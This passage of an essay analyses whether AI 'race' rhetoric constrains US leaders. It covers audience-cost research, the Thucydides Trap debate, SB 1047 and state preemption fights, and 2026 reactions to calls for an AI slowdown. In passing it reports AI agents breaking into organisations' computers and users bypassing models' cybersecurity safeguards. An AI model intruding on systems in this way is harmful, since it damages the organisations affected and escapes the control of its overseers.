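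Michael Tomz avoided this problem in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by using survey experiments. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the US president had said he would stay out and did so. Others read that he had threatened to push out the invaders but then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, its motive, its strength and whether American interests were at stake.

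Of those who read about the president who stayed out, 33 per cent disapproved of how he had handled the situation, compared with 49 per cent of those who read about the empty threat. Because readers were assigned a version at random, the increase of 16 percentage points can be attributed to the broken threat. The increase was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, and politically active people reacted especially strongly.

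So audience costs exist, at least in surveys. But a third of the respondents disapproved of a president who had kept his word, because they disliked the policy, compared with about half who disapproved of the president who had made an empty threat.

Snyder argued in 1991 that leaders can become prisoners of their own propaganda, but he was sceptical about audience costs. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), he and Erica Borghard searched the crises since 1945 for cases in which these costs had mattered and found hardly any. Leaders avoid threats that leave them no way out. The public cares more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches an earlier speech, and it may resent a national humiliation whether or not the president had made a threat. Authoritarian governments that receive threats don't seem to reason about a democratic leader's voters as the theory requires. Audience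 costs did play a secondary part in a few cases, where the public was already hawkish.

Leaders can also reduce the penalty for backing down by explaining why they did it. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* that the penalty shrinks considerably if the president says new information changed his mind. A president who wanted to slow AI down in late 2026 could have cited plenty of new information, including that AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers.

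Race talk also differs from the threat in Tomz's scenario, where everybody could see that the president had broken a promise to send troops. A promise to "win" the AI race doesn't specify any action, so it is hard to prove that a leader has broken it.

### Trump, Johnson and Cruz in September 2026

In September 2026, several prominent people in the AI industry called for it to slow down, and three leading Republicans answered by talking about China.

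Senator Ted Cruz spoke first, on Thursday 10 September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Cruz's remark about preferring American killer robots got most of the attention, but El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* also reports his reasoning. He said most technology leaders put the United States only about six months ahead. He argued that if the government shut the industry down, China would catch up in that time and then pull away, leaving Americans without the tools to defend themselves. He added that there had to be a balance.

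Two days later Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). House Speaker Mike Johnson responded on CNN the next morning. He said "that's fine" if the companies wanted to slow down, but Congress "cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

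President Trump went much further when he wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). In the same post, he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that he said pleased only China, and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In a phone call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, he called the whole thing a hoax.

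They had all said similar things before. In March, Johnson had told a technology forum that Congress must "move at the speed that victory demands", according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. In June, Cruz had said that the winning country's values would "suffuse AI", and that trillions of dollars in investment and millions of jobs were also at stake (Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026)). Trump's Action Plan had mentioned the race in its first line. This consistency tells us little about whether they felt bound by their earlier words, because people also repeat claims they believe or find useful.

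The manner of the replies is more informative. A leader who privately wanted to slow down but felt unable to say so would probably try to do it quietly, for example by asking for a study or encouraging the companies behind the scenes. Trump volunteered his opinion to a conference audience and mocked the people who disagreed. Rhetorical entrapment also needs somebody to quote the leader's earlier words, but Amodei and his supporters argued from the danger of the technology and did not accuse Trump of going back on anything.

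Johnson comes closest to sounding trapped, since he named China as the reason Congress could not act. But he also said that regulation could "smother American innovation", and in March he had warned government against "the siren song of control". Given those views, he would probably have opposed a moratorium even if China had no AI industry.

Audience costs are an even less likely explanation. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Americans were souring on AI and data centres, and that lawmakers felt growing pressure to act before the November elections. Voters in that mood seem more likely to punish a politician for blocking safety rules than for failing to win a race. A narrower audience, such as party donors or the China hawks in Congress, could still matter, and Cruz and Johnson may have been thinking of one.

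Trump's post looks like an attempt to coerce the other side rhetorically. If calls for caution please only China, then anyone who makes them is serving China, and few Americans in public life can risk appearing to do that. The post didn't silence Amodei. He was hard to portray as a friend of Beijing because he had already agreed that the democracies should keep their lead, though he differed over what followed from that. Democratic lawmakers asked Johnson to delay the coming recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards, CBS News reported. On 30 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

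Blowback is hard to rule out for any of the three politicians, because outsiders can't easily tell whether someone talked himself into a belief or always held it. But there is no sign that they ever doubted what they were saying about China. The simplest reading is that they meant it, or found that it supported a policy they already wanted.

### The companies' old arguments

Blowback fits the AI companies better, because several of them had spent years selling the argument that politicians now used against them.

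Transformer reports that OpenAI's 2025 submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, helped launch a political fund to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". On 30 November 2026 he and Sam Altman published a memo in favour of shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Amodei's earlier position was further from cooperation with China. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente strategy", in which allied countries would build AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to do the same. Authoritarian countries could then adopt liberal democracy and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military. In his September essay he still wanted to hold China back, but he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation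 with China", as quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Chinese state media made the most direct use of the companies' record. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call on AI* (2026) cited Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, and its $40 million donation to a group that wants tighter chip controls as well as AI safeguards. It concluded that the call for safety was a disguised attempt to contain China. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, a Beijing analyst described the companies as going "from racers to rule-setters". These articles aren't quite rhetorical entrapment in Schimmelfennig's sense, because they used the companies' record to discredit them rather than to hold them to a promise, and because the companies don't depend much on Chinese readers'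 good opinion.

American critics mostly attacked the companies' motives, a criticism that doesn't depend on believing in a race with China. Vice President JD Vance said their pleas for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", as quoted in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. David Sacks, who still advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and start-ups can't. He also suggested that the companies feared being sued if their products caused a damaging cyberattack.

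But when critics addressed the proposal itself, they used the argument the companies had helped to popularise. Sacks said on Fox News that China would not slow down and that the United States would have no way to check: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". It is uncertain how much of this the companies caused. Cruz and Johnson could have learned to distrust China from many other people, and Sacks, an investor in the industry, had views of his own.

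The companies' earlier talk of a race didn't stop them from changing their own conduct. In September, TechRadar noted that none of those calling for a slower pace had named a model it would delay. By the end of November, Amodei said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of VandeHei and Allen's column. But he also wanted Congress to impose limits on everyone, and Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after his first essay. The companies could stop racing, or at least ease off, more easily than they could persuade the government that the country could safely do the same.

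### Leaders who changed course anyway

Trump's own record suggests that a president is still largely free to act against his own slogan. In June 2026 his administration banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, fearing that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Anyone who thought that every delay helps China should have objected. The ban seems to have done Trump no harm, and in September he boasted that his administration had stopped AI companies, including Anthropic, from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

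Trump has been just as flexible towards China, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there. On the morning of his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two leaders then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

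On the same day, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that his country would not let anyone "stifle" the technology. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. Opposing robust regulation would rule out strong American laws as well as international ones, while opposing only globalist regulation would leave Congress free to act. He still made an agreement with Xi a few hours later.

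Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks on AI, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If so, a leader who has spent years warning that the country is about to lose the race would find it harder to approve talks than one who says it is winning.

Hawkish talk may even make it easier to compromise. Americans still say that only Nixon could go to China, because his long anti-communist record protected him from the charge of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) and found that the public was more willing to accept a conciliatory policy towards an enemy when a hawk proposed it, partly because people were more confident that the policy was wise. Hawks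 kept this advantage even when the attempt at conciliation failed.

This seems to contradict Tomz, but the two sets of experiments concern different kinds of speech. In Tomz's experiments, the president failed to carry out a specific threat. Nixon had a general reputation for toughness, and Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" adds to such a reputation without committing him to anything specific. A successor with a milder record on China would lack that protection, and Trump's language might make the same agreement look like surrender. Race talk could therefore constrain other politicians more than the one who uses it.

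The steps that suggest Trump isn't trapped by his race talk were also politically easy. A communication channel doesn't slow any American company, and the chip sales pleased Nvidia. He hasn't asked his supporters to accept a binding limit on American AI, so nobody knows how they would react. His options also narrowed in November, when the scandal around Huang encouraged hawks in Congress to push for tighter export controls. But they were responding to an alleged spy, not to anything Trump had said about a race.

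### What would show that a leader was trapped?

The best evidence would be a private record of a leader who wanted restraint but gave it up because of his own public statements. For September 2026, that might be a memo showing that Trump or Johnson accepted the case for mandatory limits and that an adviser warned him opponents would replay his speeches about beating China. An aide's account would be weaker, since aides have reasons to present a former boss as more thoughtful than he seemed. Without such evidence, it is hard to tell a trapped leader from a sincere one, because both will give the same speech.

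An experiment like Tomz's could measure part of the effect before the archives open. Respondents would read about a president who agrees with China to limit the most powerful AI systems, and half of them would also read that he had once vowed to win the AI race. If the vow lowered his approval, leaders would have reason to fear their own race talk, but if it raised his approval, they would have the hawk's advantage. The result could depend on the wording, because "we will never slow down" is much closer to a specific commitment than "we will win".

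Entrapment can also favour restraint, just as it favoured the countries waiting to join the European Union. In July 2026 Xi said that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. Trump has accepted human involvement in military decisions, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a British call for a global pact on the same principle. If either government later let AI take major military action by itself, critics could quote these statements back at it. But the EU's reluctant members gave way because they cared what the other members thought of them, and it isn't clear whose disapproval would have that effect on Washington or Beijing.

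## Does the "Thucydides Trap" warn of conflict or help to cause it?

The "Thucydides Trap" is the danger that a rising power and an established one will end up at war. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison popularised the phrase and applied it to China and the United States. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reports that prominent politicians in Washington have endorsed the idea. According to the paper, the idea's popularity and worsening relations helped revive "cold war" language, which since 2018 has included talk of an "AI cold war". Allison means the phrase as a warning, but some critics think it makes the war he fears more likely, much as others say that talk of an AI race creates one.

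### Rise and fear

Allison took the idea from Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. In a 2012 *Financial Times* article, quoted in Popik's *Thucydides Trap*, Allison identified "two crucial variables: rise and fear".

Allison explained how the trap works in a 2015 essay for *The Atlantic*, reproduced in the Belfer Center's *The Thucydides Trap*. The rising country comes to feel entitled to more influence, while the established one grows afraid and defends the existing order. Under that strain, a crisis that the two would normally contain can pull them into war. In Greece the crisis was a quarrel between two lesser cities, Corinth and Corcyra, which drew in Sparta and Athens on opposite sides. Allison wrote that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China in the coming decades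 was "more likely than not", though not inevitable. His 2017 book *Destined for War* repeated the argument. *War with China*, a review essay, quotes the book's claim that a disastrous war is "much more likely than most of us are willing to allow".

Allison puts little weight on what the rising country says it wants. He cites a 1907 memorandum in which, as he and Henry Kissinger both read it, the British diplomat Eyre Crowe argued that German naval supremacy would threaten Britain whatever Germany intended. If capability alone frightens the established power, neither a rival's reassurances nor its boasts will change that fear much.

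One of Allison's own cases suggests that a rising power's capability isn't all that determines how its rival responds. In 1901 the head of the British navy saw that the Americans could easily afford a fleet larger than Britain's, and resolved never to quarrel with them if he could avoid it. The Admiralty quietly left the United States out when it worked out how many battleships Britain needed. The American and German fleets grew in the same years, but only the German one set off a naval race. Britain had more pressing threats closer to home, and no other power in the Americas could serve as an ally against the United States.

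### The sixteen cases

Allison's team at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team relied on standard histories to decide who was rising and who was ruling, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle serious disagreements. A country could be dominant in a region or in one domain, such as control of the seas. The team counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists these cases:

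| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | War? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No |
| Early 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | Yes |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Yes |
| Early 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Yes |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Yes |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Britain | Yes |
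| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Britain | France | Yes |
| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Yes |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Yes |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | Yes |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No |
| Early 20th century | Britain | Germany | Yes |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Yes |
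| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Yes |
| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No |
| 1990s to present | Britain and France | Germany | No |

### How firm is "12 of 16"?

In *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, Hanania objects that Allison's definitions are unclear, that he leaves out other causes of war, and that his selection of cases is biased. He thinks any one of these flaws is enough to invalidate a prediction about the United States and China.

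The first entry in the table shows how much the count of wars depends on definitions. Portugal and Castile fought from 1475 to 1479 over who would rule Castile. A historian could call this a Thucydidean war on the grounds that Portugal feared a union of Castile and Aragon. Allison's team considered that reading in a footnote but decided that Portugal was trying to acquire Castile as an inheritance. If they had decided otherwise, the list would have had 13 wars in 16 cases.

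Other judgements could lower the count, because the team recorded whether a war happened but not whether a ruling power's fear helped cause it. Britain and France feared Hitler too little in the 1930s and were slow to recognise his ambitions, as the Belfer Center summary stresses. The English fought the Dutch largely to take their trade. Attributing these two wars to the rising power's ambition reduces the count to 10 of 16. Allison could reply that he counts a rising power's sense of entitlement as part of the trap, but then his thesis covers almost any war between an ambitious newcomer and an established power, including wars that reassurance could not have prevented.

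The political scientist Steve Chan wrote a book-length critique of Allison and discusses it with DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) in *H-Diplo*. One reviewer, Jack Levy, considers France's overtaking of Spain by 1648 a clear power transition. Allison's list has no separate entry for it, and because it involved a war, adding one would slightly strengthen Allison's case. Adding overlooked peaceful transitions would weaken it, and these may be easier to miss because several of the histories Allison's team used are about war and struggles for mastery. But it would take eight such transitions to bring the share of cases that ended in war down to half.

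Some of the sixteen cases are also hard to treat as separate evidence. Two come from the Second World War, and three consecutive cases involve the Hapsburgs. They were the rising power against France in 1519. By 1526 they were the ruling power, facing an Ottoman sultan whose help the defeated French king had sought against them.

| Change to Allison's list | Wars | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
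| None | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Count the Portuguese-Castilian war | 13 | 16 | 81% |
| Add France's overtaking of Spain | 13 | 17 | 76% |
| Count the Second World War once | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| Also treat the three Hapsburg cases as one | 9 | 13 | 69% |
| Attribute the Anglo-Dutch wars and the Second World War in Europe to ambition | 10 | 16 | 63% |
| Keep only rivalries that began after 1945 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

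Most of these changes leave war as the usual outcome, so disputing two or three cases doesn't refute Allison. But sixteen cases are too few to predict the next one with much confidence. Even if they were all independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval around his figure would run from about 48 to 93 per cent.

The last row also matters more than its two cases suggest, because it reflects the arrival of nuclear weapons. Most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction with preventing a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, as Allison's team acknowledges. The other peaceful case, reunified Germany, is less helpful, since American protection gave Germany little reason to arm on the scale its wealth allowed.

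Allison's team answers the charge of selection bias by saying that it sought every case rather than a sample. That would be enough to describe the past, but Allison also uses the record to judge the odds of a future war. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania notes that Allison discusses the small size of the data set in an appendix called "Seven Straw Men", and reads him as accepting that his work might not survive statistical scrutiny. In that case, the cases can illustrate how power shifts lead to war, but they can't support the claim that war is "more likely than not".

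Chan also objects that many great-power wars broke out without any power transition. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in a standard data set meet Allison's criteria. Levy agrees with Chan that a power shift is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but adds that it could still make war much more likely.

### What Thucydides wrote

In Allison's version of Thucydides's sentence, Athens's rise and Sparta's fear "made war inevitable". Chan quotes a different translation, in which the growth of Athenian power is the "truest cause" but "the least spoken of". He argues that the rest of Thucydides's history describes several paths to war, some involving anger, envy and arrogance. Levy finds this plausible and cites work by Jonathan Kirshner in support. Another reviewer, Ayşe Zarakol, says that Allison named his own argument after Thucydides to make it look timeless.

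The Strategy Bridge's *Destined for Competition* accepts that China is gaining power in the modern sense, but argues that Thucydides would not have used the word that way. McKinney (2017), in *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap*, defends Allison against a harsh reviewer but concedes that Allison's reading has problems.

None of this shows that power shifts are safe. Allison could have misread Thucydides and still be right about Britain and Germany. But he loses some of the authority of an ancient text, and that authority may be part of why politicians like the phrase.

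### A warning or a self-fulfilling prophecy?

Chan also worries that talk of dangerous power transitions could change how leaders handle them, and so help cause the wars that scholars predict. An American official who accepts Allison's thesis has a reason to confront China soon, before it grows stronger. Levy calls this the motive for preventive war. A Chinese official who accepts it may conclude that the Americans will try to contain China however it behaves, so China has little to gain from restraint.

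Michael Vlahos, quoted in The American Conservative's *Traps and Avoidable Wars*, similarly argues that Allison gives a possible war "an aura of inevitability" and makes it more likely by presenting it as a classical tragedy.

The best historical evidence for this worry comes from Allison's own team. According to its summaries, "general fatalism" about a coming European war made German leaders more aggressive before 1914, and many of them wanted to fight while they could still beat Russia. The Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus came to see a clash with the Hapsburgs as "inevitable" before he attacked them in 1630, and Japan's leaders thought the same about a clash with the United States in 1941. But these leaders all reached that conclusion without an academic theory, so a book may add less to such fears than the critics suppose. Some of them may have judged their rivals correctly, in which case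 their belief was not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Zarakol thinks arguing over Allison's evidence will do little good. She compares his thesis to the astrology of early modern courts, where people believed that a conjunction of Jupiter and Saturn could mark out a universal sovereign. Rulers such as the Mughal emperor Akbar claimed the title "Lord of Conjunction", which gave them real authority because their subjects believed in it too. A critic could have found errors in the star charts without weakening anyone's faith in astrology. Similarly, she argues, the link between power transitions and conflict will keep some predictive force as long as leaders, especially in China, think in terms of competing great powers.

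Allison wants his warning to prevent war. "I am writing this history to help people not make mistakes," he told Politico, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *America and China* (2017). In his 2015 essay, he argued that people underestimate the danger and that this adds to it. He described how Theodore Roosevelt asked Kaiser Wilhelm II in 1910 about a pause in the naval race with Britain. Wilhelm refused to consider one, but assured Roosevelt that war was unthinkable because "I ADORE ENGLAND!" A leader who thinks war is impossible sees no need for concessions to prevent it. If Allison's warning frightens leaders into making concessions that prevent war, it will be a self-defeating prophecy.

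Both effects can occur in the assurance game, where a government should hold back only if it puts the probability p that its rival will do the same above 2/3. Suppose that leaders read Allison and decide that a race is likely to end in war, so that the value of racing against another racer falls from 2 to 1. Racing is now worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and restraint is still worth 4p, so a government should hold back if p is above 1/2. A government that puts p at 0.6 would have raced before and will now hold back. But if its leaders also conclude from the book that rising and ruling powers nearly always fight, their estimate of p may fall as well. If it falls to 0.45, they will race even though they now think a race is more dangerous.

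Allison's caveats should help the phrase serve as a warning, while his title should make it more likely to contribute to conflict. Yuan-kang Wang, who reviewed Chan's book with Levy and Zarakol, defends historical analogies as powerful warnings that can mobilise people to prevent a disaster. Chan grants that this can happen but thinks Allison's sensational presentation overshadows his caveats. He also suspects that policymakers often use ideas about power transition to support policies they already favour. In those cases, the phrase may help win support for a policy without having caused it.

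### Xi Jinping's use of the phrase

Xi Jinping has used the phrase "Thucydides Trap" for more than a decade. De Guzman (2026), in *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap*, calls it China's favourite Greek reference for its relations with the United States. In Seattle in September 2015, Xi said, "There is no such thing as the so-called Thucydides Trap", but added that major countries might create such traps for themselves if they kept making strategic miscalculations. Allison's critics make a similar argument, but Allison quoted Xi's remarks in his essay to support his own view that escaping the trap takes great effort.

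By 2026 Xi was speaking of the trap as something to overcome. In Beijing on 14 May he asked whether the two countries could do so and "create a new paradigm of major country relations" (NDTV, *Xi Aims To Overcome 'Thucydides Trap' In Talks With Trump*). At the White House in September he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (Wang, 2026) suggests this may have been the most consequential sentence of the visit.

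A Chinese leader can cite the Thucydides Trap to ask the United States to make room for China, and present the request as a way to prevent war. Allison's account supports such a request, because he says that whenever an established power and its challenger avoided war, both had to make "huge, painful adjustments." To accept, the United States might have to make serious concessions. Chan, who rejects Allison's thesis but also wants Washington to accommodate China's rise, would have it reduce its support for Taiwan.

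Americans have disagreed about what Xi means. In CNA's *Xi's 'Thucydides' Trap' warning during summit with Trump revives debate*, Allison says that Xi understands the lesson "deeply" and that both presidents want to avoid the trap. Hilden's *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face* reports that two critics took Xi's warning as an insult in September. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, said Xi meant that China was rising and the United States declining, and found it "kinda weird" that President Trump let the remark go. The strategist Phillips O'Brien interpreted the remark the same way.

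Trump's silence could mean that he agreed with Xi, missed the implication or didn't want to spoil the summit. McFaul and O'Brien objected to the suggestion of American decline and did not claim that Xi had threatened anyone. Still, their reaction shows a weakness in using the phrase to reassure, because nobody can use it without saying which country is rising.

### Is a lead in AI this kind of power shift?

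Allison has written about AI both as a contest and as a shared danger. In early 2020, his *National Interest* essay *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* warned Americans that China had become a serious competitor and could overtake them. In 2023, he and Kissinger argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the two countries should begin talks on AI arms control. The two positions are compatible, but a reader of only the first essay could easily take it as a call to race.

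A lead in AI could count as a power shift under his team's rules, which allow for dominance in a single domain. But the shift might be the opposite of the one his thesis describes. The United States is ahead in AI and has a large lead in chips. If it also reached superintelligence first, it would pull further ahead as the ruling power, and China would be the country with a reason to act before it was too late. China would then resemble Germany in 1914, which feared that it would soon be helpless against Russia.

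AI could also shift the balance of power much faster than China's economic rise did. By Allison's figures, China's economy grew from 10 per cent of America's in 1980 to 101 per cent in 2014, after adjusting for prices, so governments had decades to see the change coming. Rendall and colleagues warn that superintelligence could arrive very quickly, and that the two sides might judge its effect on the balance of power so differently that both entered a war expecting to win. They add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Britain made its concessions to the United States over several years, and a shift that took a few months would leave no time for that. If AI spreads more slowly, it will be one part of national power among many, and Allison's thesis will apply to the overall balance rather than to AI.

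Chan points out that a war could also break out because leaders believe in a power transition that isn't taking place. The Crimean War is close to an example. Britain and France fought Russia in the 1850s partly because its growing empire and huge army alarmed them, and only the war revealed how weak it was. According to He and Heeks, critics of the "AI cold war" narrative similarly accuse Americans of exaggerating China's AI capabilities.

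Another of Allison's cases is relevant to the chip export controls. The United States cut off Japan's oil in August 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. The American ambassador in Tokyo had written in his diary of a "vicious circle of reprisals and counter reprisals" that would end in war. The chip controls also deny a rival something it needs, but Japan depended almost entirely on imported oil and saw the embargo as a mortal threat. China has been under the controls for four years, and when Washington offered to sell it better chips, Beijing told its companies to hold back from buying them.

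## Does race talk close off safety rules and cooperation?

Race talk could do harm even if it doesn't make war between the United States and China more likely. It could persuade lawmakers to drop safety rules, lead developers to skip precautions, or discourage scientists and officials from working with their foreign counterparts. American lawmakers often hear that regulation would let China win, but the people who tell them this usually have other reasons for opposing regulation.

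### The case for putting off regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that governments should postpone safety rules until they have beaten their rivals. He sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He asks whether deregulation would make a country safer if the race were real, not whether the race is real. For deregulation to do that, extra speed has to produce a lasting lead, rules have to slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first has to add more security than hasty deployment takes away.

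His best evidence is about how long a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure at the time. These figures are old for AI, and a popularity test may miss differences on harder tasks. But if rivals can close a gap within months, the United States could also recover from a few months' delay from a safety rule. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage won't find this reassuring, because they think a few months could permanently decide who wins.

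Abiri has weaker evidence for his claim that well-designed rules rarely hold back innovation. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, which has generally had small effects on competitiveness. But complying with an environmental rule, for example by fitting a filter to a factory, is quite different from delaying the release of an AI model.

Abiri finds a milder version of the same argument in China. In July 2023 the Chinese government dropped a proposal to make companies obtain a licence before offering generative AI, but it kept compulsory algorithm filings, security assessments and strict rules on content. These rules have more to do with political control than with catastrophic accidents. Abiri concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, and he doesn't show that either country relaxed a rule because the other had.

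### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. It would have required developers to publish how they prevented large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down, and they could have been held liable for catastrophes.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm's letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, also warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", but most of its objections were about start-ups, criminal penalties for false statements, vague wording and the constitutional limits on a state's powers (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

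Other opponents emphasized China even less. OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once in a letter that mainly argued for federal rules instead of state ones. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models rather than their misuse. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed the bill. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they thought the science of AI safety was too immature and worried about open-source software and the state's economy.

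Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions China. He objects that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Marc Andreessen, the investment firm's co-founder, thanked Newsom for the veto and praised "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute".

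Newsom may have had reasons that he left out of his veto message, and wanting to keep AI companies in California is hard to separate from wanting to keep America ahead. But objections from local companies and eight members of Congress from his own party were enough to explain a veto without any rivalry with China. The argument about China probably helped the campaign for a veto but didn't decide the outcome.

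### The fight over state laws

The argument about China played a larger part in the federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the country would lose the race without it. Senator Ted Cruz said that month the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in Abiri).

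The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The race argument was too weak to save the ban, but we can't tell from the vote how many of the senators who had made the argument believed it, since nearly all of them must have voted with the majority.

AI companies kept using the race argument. A month later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California that Chinese companies would "benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors", and compared state AI rules to hampering California's aerospace industry during the Space Race. President Trump then tried to bypass Congress with an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some broadband funding to states whose laws his administration considered "onerous".

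The order may have had some effect. In May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. But a year of attempts to override state laws had produced no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants a single national rulebook. That count covers all AI bills, not just those about the most advanced models.

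CCIA's own case is mainly about cost and consistency. In a December 2026 debate, its head, Matt Schruers, said that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company that sells in fifty states would prefer one set of rules regardless of who its foreign competitors were.

By then the politics had also shifted towards regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Democrats won both houses. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would have overridden state laws for three years. In November one of the draft's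 two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones.

Race talk may do more to prevent federal rules than to repeal state ones. Speaker Mike Johnson cited China when he ruled out a moratorium in September. A bill needs a majority in both houses to pass, but it can fail without a vote if a few leaders prefer to wait. There is then no voting record from which to judge why it failed.

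### Why a close rival makes developers less careful

Developers might cut back on safety even where the law stays the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out the best-known model of how this could happen. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

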